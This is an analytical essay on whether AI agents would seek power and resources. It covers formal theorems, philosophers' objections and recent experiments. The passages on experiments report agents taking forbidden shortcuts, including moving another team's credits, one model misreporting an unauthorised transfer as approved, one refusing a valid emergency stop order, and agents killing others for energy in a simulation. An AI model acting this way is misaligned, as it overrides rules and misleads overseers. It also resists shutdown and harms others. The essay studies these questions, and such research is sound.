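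If the agent leaves region h alone, its total is

H + V(r)

If it strips the region, gaining g units at a cost of k units, its total is

H + V(r + g − k)

H is in both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice. Stripping the region is the better plan whenever g is greater than k and the agent has any use for the difference elsewhere. This is the by-product argument in mathematical form. The agent strips region h to use its resources elsewhere, and gains nothing from either harming or sparing the people there.

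The amount k that the agent uses up in stripping the region includes whatever it would lose to people who resisted. If living humans would supply t units through trade, the agent strips the region only if that leaves it better off than trading, which requires g > t + k. This is the inequality behind premise 5 with W set to zero, measured in resources instead of progress towards the goal. Suppose the region would yield 100 units, stripping it would use up 30 and trade would bring in 20. The agent gains 70 by stripping and only 20 by trading, so it strips. If people could raise the 30 to 85, it would gain only 15 by stripping and would trade instead.

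The published theorems use what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that gives back every resource it uses and produces at least one more. They compare it to making solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. If a cheap lunch in region h is compatible with the agent's other plans, and its resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, then every optimal plan takes something from region h.

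The theorem would hold even if the agent only put a single solar panel in a field, which is much less than stripping the region. To show that the agent would strip the region, we have to repeat the argument for whatever is left, until the next item takes more resources to acquire than it yields or the agent has no use for it.

Another of their theorems covers an agent that cares a little about region h. Let Δ be the largest difference the state of region h can make to the agent's utility. Suppose the agent could get 100 units of utility from the other regions without touching region h, or 130 from them by using region h's resources, a gain of 30. If Δ is 20, the agent will take the resources, because even the worst outcome in region h would reduce its utility by less than it gained. If Δ is 40, the theorem does not establish whether it will.

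### A universe made of bits

A toy example in the same paper shows an agent stripping a region completely. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. The agent can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

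Suppose the agent doesn't care about region h, which contains 1, 0, 1, and the only other region contains 0, 0, 0. If the agent leaves region h alone, it can burn one of its own zeros to turn another into a 1, which gives it a single 1. If it burns all three cells in region h, it has the energy to turn all three of its own cells into 1s. The calculation would be the same if the pattern 1, 0, 1 stood for a library or a city. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions start with at least as many zeros as region h has cells, every optimal plan burns all of region h or all but one cell.

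An agent that does care about region h turns as many of its cells into 1s as is worthwhile and burns the rest, so people who liked the pattern 1, 0, 1 would still lose it. This result depends on the goal chosen for the example, which counts only 1s. An agent that valued the pattern itself would have a reason to keep it. The example does show that caring about what happens in a place is different from caring about what its inhabitants want.

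Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Richer regions elsewhere do not protect region h, because the agent can strip them and region h as well. Region h is safe only if stripping it would cost more than it would yield. They think this unlikely for the Earth, where a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million joules in living matter. The living matter on an average square metre therefore holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so the agent would have much more reason to want the land than the creatures on it. These figures are estimates of g, however, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no similar estimate of k, the cost of taking the land from the people who live there.

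The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The numbers of regions, states, actions and resources are all finite, and the result of each action is certain. The agent knows all of this and always finds a best plan. Only the final state counts, so delay doesn't matter. The agent is the only decision-maker, and the model treats people and rival agents as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, which makes threats to its own survival awkward to model.

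The model assumes that regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, so an agent that leaves region h alone does it no harm. This is too optimistic, because waste heat and pollution from real factories could harm people even if the agent took nothing from where they live.

### Counting reward functions

The Regional Allocation Model shows what an indifferent agent would do if it had a use for more resources, but not how many possible goals would give it such a use. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about a closely related quantity, the share of goals for which an agent does better by keeping its options open.

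The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through rewards. The model consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time.

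There are infinitely many reward functions, so the paper has to define what "most" of them favour. It takes one reward function and reassigns its numbers to the states in every possible way. It then counts how many of these shuffled versions make action a better than action b, and how many make b better, ignoring ties. Most reward functions favour a over b, in the paper's sense, if a's count is at least as high as b's whichever reward function one starts from.

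For example, suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to state A, where it stays forever. Right leads to a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. Only the agent's long-run average reward counts, so the reward for passing through the junction makes no difference.

Draw the rewards for A, B, C and D independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the chance of a tie zero. Nothing distinguishes the four states in advance, so each has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. Three of them are on the right, so going right is optimal three times in four. If the right-hand side has k end states instead of three, the probability is

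k / (k + 1)

This comes to 90 per cent for nine end states and 99 per cent for ninety-nine. The shape of the distribution makes no difference.

Shuffling the rewards gives the same answer without any random draws. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. Six of them give the 4 to A, and the other 18 give it to a state on the right, so going right is best in 18 of the 24 cases. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for A and 0 for everything else should still go left. The theorem is about how many possible goals favor going right, and it does not rule out any particular goal.

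The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare A with the junction and be equally likely to choose either.

Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which they represent as a state that the agent can never leave, like A. An agent that stays on can usually reach many other end states, so for most reward functions a patient agent should avoid shutdown. They make the same point about Pac-Man. A dead player can't reach any other state, so under most reward functions it is better to avoid the ghosts, even when the reward has nothing to do with the game's own score.

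### Options, power and resources

The same paper defines a state's power as the average, over a chosen range of reward functions, of how well an agent can do from there. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can earn starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. If the rewards in the example are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a very patient agent has a power of ½ at A and ¾ at the junction.

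Seeking power in this sense is not always the best plan. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment, also included in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in which one choice leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, but the more powerful choice is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Options can also be hard to rank by power, which is why Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents would seek power but suspects that it may predict little.

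Power also depends on what an agent knows how to do. An appendix to the 2019 paper compares two junctions. The first leads to two end states that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that knew every action would have more power at the second junction, but one that had to search by trial and error would do better at the first, because it would almost certainly never find the two hidden states. This fits Bostrom's point about technology, since a more capable agent could get more out of the same resources.

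Having more options is also different from having more land or energy, although an agent with more energy can usually do everything it could do with less, and other things besides. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others.

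Their main theorem holds under these conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- Rewards depend on the current state and not on how the agent got there.
- The agent follows a policy that is optimal for its average reward over unlimited time.
- The larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping some states around turns every outcome in the smaller set into one in the larger.
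- These outcomes share no states with any other long-run outcome that could be best for some reward function.
- Every shuffled reward function counts equally.

The last condition is the easiest to question, because developers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents would pursue it. In these models, the second claim follows from the first because an agent with an optimal policy is assumed to always do what helps most. It is uncertain whether real systems would do the same.

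*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a follow-up theorem that doesn't require the agent to be optimal. It covers any decision-maker that can be redirected from one set of outcomes to a larger one by changing a setting. For example, a decision-maker might choose A when a dial is set to 1 and B when it is set to any number from 2 to 6. It chooses B at five of the six settings, although it isn't optimising anything. The theorem does not apply to a decision-maker that chooses A at every setting. This version could be more relevant than the original to trained AI systems, which are rarely optimal but which developers can train towards many different goals.

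## Whether agents would act on that reason

The mathematical models assume that an agent always does whatever helps its goal most. People rarely behave like that, and several philosophers doubt that AI systems would either. Most of these philosophers accept that resources are useful, but they dispute that agents would therefore take the ones humans depend on.

### Robbing a bank

Thorstad splits instrumental convergence into three claims, each stronger than the one before:

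- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power and resources, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom goes from the first claim to the second in a single sentence of his definition and doesn't mention degree. Thorstad objects that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing. He argues that to predict a catastrophe, we would need to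 show that agents care so little about the consequences that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

A defender can answer that the example depends on Thorstad's other values. An agent that gave humans no weight would lack most of those values, so the comparison fails for the agents that premise 2 describes. Ordinary scruples also stop people from taking land less reliably than they stop people from robbing banks. Many settlers who farmed Indigenous land in North America would presumably never have robbed anyone at gunpoint.

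The objection does little to weaken premise 3, which is only that agents would seek more resources. But people often infer disaster directly from the usefulness of resources, and the objection does show that they also need to defend premises 2 and 5.

### How severe the misalignment would have to be

The usual defence of premise 2 is that companies will deploy many misaligned agents. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to matter.

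In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent treats some forms of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", an agent may treat disempowerment as very bad, but it values another goal so highly that an achievable amount of success at that goal would outweigh the harm. Suppose a well-designed agent would score the loss of humanity's control over its future at minus one million. An agent that scored it at minus ten would be underweighting it. If an agent scored it at minus one million but also gave itself a point for every paperclip and could make two million of them, the value of the paperclips would swamp the harm.

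The two kinds roughly match two terms in the inequality behind premise 5. Underweighting makes W, the worth of human survival to the agent, too small, and swamping makes C, its gain from using the humans' share, too large. Swamping is the less familiar danger because it could affect an agent that cares about people. Capping C below W would prevent it. For example, if the agent could never score more than a thousand points for paperclips, however many it made, they could not outweigh a loss of a million points from human extinction.

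Thorstad considers several reasons to expect severe misalignment. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. An agent may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may also not notice a bad goal, especially if the agent has a reason to hide it. Thorstad accepts that all this happens, but he says that no known example is nearly as severe as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and that many involve very simple systems. He expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer and smaller.

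The known accidents have been small partly because the systems involved had limited capabilities, so their size is less reassuring than it seems. The harm from a mistake depends on what the agent can do as well as on how wrong its goal is. An agent that hoards keys in a game can't hurt anyone. If a much more capable agent hoarded power stations for the same sort of reason, its error might be no larger, but people would go without electricity.

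Thorstad is still right that "misaligned" is too broad a term. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that future agents will be misaligned in some way should be noticeably less sure of premise 2, which requires those agents to give human survival little or no weight. The objection moderately weakens premise 2, but defenders can use swamping to reach a similar result without assuming that agents are completely indifferent to human survival.

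### Understanding a moral limit

Older stories about AI often involve a machine that takes an instruction too literally. Stuart Russell imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

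The same model also rejected the idea of collecting keys and ignoring chests. Thorstad concludes that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality or instructions so poorly that it would need its goals given as a crude formula. In his 2024 paper, he uses the term "wise fool problem" for the mistake some arguments make of treating an agent as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to represent the reasons against doing so.

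But a person can understand a moral rule without being motivated to follow it. A fraudster usually knows that fraud is wrong, and may be better at it because they know what honest people expect. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis leaves this possibility open. Thorstad (2024) also separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that anyone who thinks a superintelligence would lack the motivation has to argue for that rather than assume it.

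The GPT-4o exchange is evidence of understanding but much weaker evidence of motivation, because the model was answering a question about an imaginary case and gave up nothing by refusing. Developers also train chatbots to give acceptable answers, and an agent that meant to harm people would have reason to give the same answer. To learn what motivates an agent, we would have to watch what it does when a moral limit gets in the way of its task.

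An AI that understands morality is much less likely to harm everyone because it misread a sentence, which is one way premise 2 could be true. This understanding also helps developers, since an agent can't care about a limit it doesn't understand. But it offers less protection against an agent that understands the limit and gives it no weight, so it only modestly weakens the case for premise 2.

### What counting goals can prove

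Thorstad also raises three objections to the theorem by Turner and colleagues, which counts the reward functions that favour keeping options open.

His complaint about "premise shifting" is that the theorem supports a different claim from the one in dispute. The theorem suggests that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, which would make a dangerous agent harder to stop but doesn't establish that the agent would be dangerous. Power, in the theorem's sense, is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales. The by-product argument's answer, which comes from premise 2 rather than the theorem, is that a goal can sound kind and still leave humans out. An agent that cared only about whales could still use land and energy that people need.

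The next objection supposes that developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. In the earlier example, an agent chose between state A and a junction leading to B, C and D, and A was best in one case out of four. If A is shutdown and developers replace it with 12 dream states, the chance that the best state is in Dreamland is 12 in 15, or 80 per cent. By the same reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland.

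Thorstad thinks defenders face a dilemma. If the prediction is right, the threat is easy to fix. If a clever agent would instead see that the dream states are all very similar and value them about equally, we can't predict its behaviour by counting states, which also weakens the original result.

The second option is the sensible one. A power station is useful to an agent because of what the agent can do with the electricity, however many states a modeller draws. An agent that wants to win chess games against people gets nothing from Dreamland, however large it is. Omohundro's informal argument therefore still holds, but the exact proportions in the theorem no longer describe how likely real agents are to take any given action.

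The third objection is that we can't infer an agent's actual goals from shuffled ones. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the acts, and 18 of them make some crime the best choice. This doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his values came from his upbringing and weren't assigned at random. Adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

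Like a person's upbringing, an AI's training doesn't set its goals at random, though it may be less reliable than a decent upbringing. If developers often reward the wrong behaviour, some bad goals could be quite likely. We would have to study the training to find out, and counting the possible bad goals is little help. Turner and colleagues' later theorem about retargetable decision-makers has much the same problem, since its result depends on which settings developers use.

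In the Regional Allocation Model, an agent strips a region it doesn't care about of resources. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. The people who design an agent would presumably give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. They could also have the agent multiply the value of each act by its estimate of the chance that humans would judge the act not to be catastrophic. An act worth 100 with a 10 per cent chance of passing would then score 10, while an act worth 20 with a 99 per cent chance would score 19.8 and be chosen instead.

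This fix is easy in a model, where the designer specifies the weights. In a trained system nobody specifies them, so developers would have to get the agent to estimate human judgement honestly and to care about the estimate, which is most of the alignment problem. Still, Thorstad's objections seriously weaken the theorems as forecasts. They remove most of the support that the mathematics of counting goals seemed to give Premise 3, but almost none of the support from ordinary reasoning about the uses of energy and matter.

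### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow concedes much to the defenders. He supposes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what we could predict about her choices. He first distinguishes valuing something from pursuing it. For example, being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

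In his model, a "world" is a complete way that history might go, and D(W) measures how well world W satisfies Sia's desires. If P(W) is the probability of world W when she does act A, the expected utility of A is

EU(A) = P(W₁)D(W₁) + P(W₂)D(W₂) + … + P(Wₙ)D(Wₙ)

Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. We don't know her desires, so our estimate of how much she values a world is the same for every world. We think the true value is as likely to be above that estimate as below it by the same amount, and we learn nothing about how much she values one world from how much she values another.

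With only two acts to choose from, such as calculating digits of pi or pausing to repurpose humanity's atoms, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The difference between the two acts' expected utilities is a sum of terms that are each as likely to be positive as negative, so the total is too.

With three or more acts, some become likelier than others. Gallow adds the assumption that the values follow a bell curve, and finds that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. Our uncertainty about an act's expected utility is proportional to

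√(P(W₁)² + P(W₂)² + … + P(Wₙ)²)

The spread is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and ½ for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more often the best or the worst of the group. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that, when Sia can care about the acts themselves as well as their results, each act has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen from three, and at least 12.5 per cent from four.

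Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of decisions. She often prefers to keep her present desires, and she tends to favour choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose she sees a different prize each day for a hundred days, and the game ends as soon as she takes one. Other things being equal, the chance that the first day's prize is her favourite is one in a hundred, so she will almost certainly wait.

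Gallow gives an example in which this is not a reason for Sia to stay alive and gather power, though it seems like one. Each day, Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, because only that choice leads to further choices. Other things being equal, if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

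Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but very unlikely to do either. Extermination might also go against her biases, since people would respond unpredictably and a world without them might offer fewer choices.

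A reader of the earlier draft, which Gallow posted as *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that most agents with random goals would gather technology and resources early to have more control later. Gallow answered that two biases work in opposite directions. More plans begin with gathering resources, which favors that choice, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

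The reader then pointed out a gap in the argument, which is that the result about even odds compares two complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about first moves. Suppose Sia has ten possible plans, and nine begin with improving her technology. Each of the nine is as likely to lose to the tenth as to beat it. But if all ten are equally likely to be the best, there is a 90 per cent chance that the best plan begins with improving her technology.

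To remove both biases, the reader suggested a version in which every outcome is predictable, the number of options stays the same, and better technology makes each action change the world ten times as much. Sia's advantage then comes from her greater reach, which is closer to what people usually mean by power.

Other readers objected to the assumption that we can learn nothing about Sia's opinion of one world from her opinion of another. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably like a world with 1,001. Without such patterns, it is hard to say what having a goal would mean, and unsurprising that general-purpose resources look less useful.

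If we know nothing about an agent's desires, Gallow's result means we can't conclude that it will almost certainly seek resources. He concludes that we need evidence about the desires AI systems are likely to have. This slightly weakens premise 3, mainly for people who had based it on random goals. The effect is small because Gallow's model leaves out much of what makes land and energy useful.

### Whether agents would keep their goals

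*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes a part of the thesis that Gallow mostly accepts, the claim that a rational agent will try to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to take a means that the goal requires. But an agent that drops its goal of making paperclips no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has.

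One reply is that the agent still wants paperclips while it is deciding whether to change. It can foresee that it won't make any if it changes, and this gives it a reason to refuse. It is disputed whether rationality requires the agent to act on that reason, but it could well do so even if not required to.

Even if the objection succeeds, agents would still have a reason to acquire resources, because an agent that might change its goals next year would still benefit from more energy this year. The objection mainly affects the sixth premise, that nobody stops the agents, since people could more easily correct an agent that didn't defend its goals. But the effect is slight, because an agent that is free to change its goals may still not want to change them.

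### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney tries to find a definition of power that would let us predict an agent's choices without knowing its goals. He describes a position by the outcomes an agent could bring about from there, and with what probabilities. One position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose it, but might not, since the extra possibilities may not interest it.

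A stronger result holds if a position would let the agent do at least slightly better whatever it wanted. Any agent that cares at all about what happens will almost surely choose such a position. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might come close to meeting this condition, because they help with nearly everything. But he notes that real choices almost always involve trade-offs. For example, an agent that spends a year building power stations can't spend that year on something else.

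The ranking can fail when each position offers something the other lacks. Suppose an agent must choose between two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

An easy-to-please agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, gets an expected value of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. The first agent prefers the veto and the second prefers the boost, so we cannot use a general measure of power to predict which they will choose. Tarsney proves that every ranking of all possible positions will fail in some cases like this, unless we know more about how the agents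 got their goals.

The problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power includes both the veto and the boost. The agent still has to consider the risk of failure. Suppose it values its best outcome at 1 and the result of a failed bid for power at 0. If it expects 0.95 from leaving things as they are, it will try only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent, but if it expects 0.1, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. An agent that finds the present world nearly worthless is therefore much more dangerous than one that is fairly content with it.

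Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and trying for it has serious downsides. A defender can reply that even a modest probability of power-seeking is alarming. As Tarsney says, a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

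In his sense of power, one agent can have power without anyone else having less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each of them has complete power over the pizza. Land and energy are different, because two parties can't use the same field for different purposes or both use the same unit of electricity. The by-product argument is about such resources, so it avoids some of the difficulty of showing that one agent's power would harm another.

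Tarsney's argument is a good reason to be less confident in premise 3 for agents that face rivals and real trade-offs, but it barely weakens the premise for an agent that could gain control of nearly everything at little risk.

### Goals that are finished by Friday

Many goals don't require much of a planet's resources. Gallow supposes that Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She doesn't need to improve her mind, develop new technology or reuse anyone's atoms, and doing so would only delay the delivery.

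Bostrom's goal of making 32 paperclips might lead an agent to keep checking its count forever, because it loses nothing by checking. The milk goal is different because Sia would lose time that she cares about. A deadline would restrain an agent even more. If its task ends on Friday and it gives no weight to anything afterwards, a factory that takes two years to build is worthless to it.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, makes a more general objection based on what it means for an act to promote a goal. On the account Sharadin favours, this depends on how the act compares with the alternatives. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its work, and renting a second data centre would raise this to 99 per cent. Seizing the national grid might add another hundredth of a percentage point, but it would also create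 new problems and enemies. A moderate amount of power provides nearly all the benefit, so the agent has little reason to want an extreme amount.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) offers several replies. An agent far superior to humans might find it so easy to disempower them that even a small gain would be worth the effort. It might also pursue the direct and indirect routes together, as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in less urgent ways. And some goals, such as "maximize pleasure", have no limit in time or space, unlike "have fun tonight", so an agent with such a goal could always use more resources.

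Gallow is suspicious of the first reply, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want, and we are supposed to know nothing about what Sia wants. This is fair for costs such as boredom or guilt, but a more capable agent could also use less fuel and break fewer machines when taking a field, which would leave it with more resources whatever it wanted.

The reply about open-ended goals matters most because it makes the dispute depend on what companies will build. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals. A company can give an agent a budget and a deadline for booking a flight, but it may never want an agent to stop increasing its profits. Even if an instruction is limited, training could leave the agent with a broader goal than the one its user typed.

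They also consider whether an agent might have no overall goal. Training might instead produce a collection of habits set off by different situations, and an agent like that wouldn't necessarily expand without limit. They reply that an AI able to do nearly all intellectual work would have to plan, and an agent that plans can notice that resources are useful. Habits can also be dangerous if training has rewarded the ones that gather resources. Habits are therefore a less dependable protection than a deadline the agent cares about.

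The objection from limited goals weakens premise 3 more than the other objections do. The premise is close to false for an agent whose goal ends with the task and treats delay as a loss, but the objection has almost no effect for an agent with an open-ended goal. How much it weakens the premise overall depends on how many agents have each kind of goal, and on whether a few expansionist agents would be enough to cause the harm.

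## What tests and incidents show about agents taking resources

Until recently, the dispute over whether agents would take resources was about hypothetical agents. Since 2025 researchers have tested real ones, mostly in simulated offices and computer systems, and in July 2026 a large group of agents broke into a real company. In each case, it helps to ask whether the agents sought resources beyond their task, whether they weighed the harm to others, and whether the prompt or the design of the test produced the behaviour.

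### Agents as system administrators

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in charge of a Linux computer and monitored them for power-seeking. The paper defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. Each run was one conversation containing ten ordinary jobs, such as configuring a server or creating a user account, with up to 25 turns per job.

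Every model did ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The baseline prompt applied no special pressure. The other three prompts included a threat to terminate the model if fewer than 70 per cent of its tests passed, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, or both.

Another language model judged the transcripts and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8 per cent. Human checkers agreed with 40 of those judgments. After correction for the errors, the rate ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Threats did not raise the average rate, which before correction was 2 per cent at baseline and 1 per cent with the termination threat alone.

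Resource acquisition, the category closest to premise 3, averaged 0.87 per cent before correction. The category also included scanning networks and collecting data that the task didn't require, so the models took resources such as computing power less often than this. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score probably came from confusion. The prompt listed the names of all ten tasks, and the model sometimes guessed what the next one involved and started work without instructions.

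Low rates can also mean that a test is missing something. As a check, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge can therefore detect blatant power-seeking, but subtle power-seeking is much harder to spot. The researchers also tuned the judge to ignore unneeded use of administrator rights where this is standard practice, and they checked only a sample of the tasks it passed as harmless. Azarm and colleagues add that their runs may be too short for instrumental goals to emerge.

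The experiment offers little evidence about concern for others, because each model worked on an isolated machine. It offers more evidence about what triggers the behaviour. The rate was 8.7 per cent for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 per cent for those that took five or fewer, so getting stuck seems to have mattered more than being threatened. In one of the more worrying results, which didn't involve resources, Claude Opus 4.6 usually refused an emergency order to abandon its work because it thought the message was a trick, even though the order carried the correct code. This is relevant to premise 6, since people can't easily stop an agent that doubts their orders are real.

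### Another team's credits

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) put agents in more tempting situations. Each of its seven office tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually prohibited. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running while its team was short of credits, and it could take another team's without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could use a higher-priority account that nobody had assigned to it.

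They wanted realistic tasks with clear rules because ambiguous instructions can explain much of the shutdown resistance in earlier experiments. They consider the test in He and colleagues' *Evaluating the paperclip maximizer* (2025) narrower and less realistic than their own.

Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent), including some in which the policy allowed it. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks, including the credits task, produced 73 of the cases, and the other four, including the one with the higher-priority account, produced 13.

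The comparisons between versions are more informative than the average. When the shortcut was against the rules, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 if the researchers blocked that procedure. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. When policy allowed the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. This is modest evidence that agents take resources because the resources are useful, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

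But there were limits to what the agents took. When its team was 500 credits short and the official procedure was blocked, a model called GLM-5.1 moved exactly 500 credits from another team. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke a rule, but it behaved more like Sharadin's agent, which has little use for extreme amounts of power, than like Bostrom's agent, which never stops checking its paperclips.

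Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 83 cases in which the transcript clearly showed an agent taking the shortcut to further its task. The agent had tried the official procedure first in 74 of these cases, and had opened a document that set out the limits in 69. GLM-5.1 justified its transfer of another team's credits by saying that the service had to keep running and that finance could see the records. Neither reason shows that the other team could spare the credits. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance, although this does not establish that it meant to deceive anyone.

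The design of the test clearly affected the results, because the researchers built the shortcuts and blocked the procedures. But the prompts never mentioned the shortcuts, and few agents seem to have been acting for the benefit of evaluators, since only 11 transcripts contained a clear remark about being in a test. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents facing a blocked procedure took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

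Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that they recorded behaviour, not motives, and that their results do not confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Their tasks were short and had no live users, no lasting consequences and no other agents to work with.

### Killing for energy in a simulation

In both of those experiments, the stakes for everyone else were low. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) simulated competition for energy that agents needed to survive. The agents lived on a grid, used up energy every turn and died when it ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt gave them the rules but no goal.

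In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. One attacker showed some awareness of the harm but went ahead anyway, telling its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

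For comparison, Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's attacks when the sentence was absent may reflect a genuine survival instinct.

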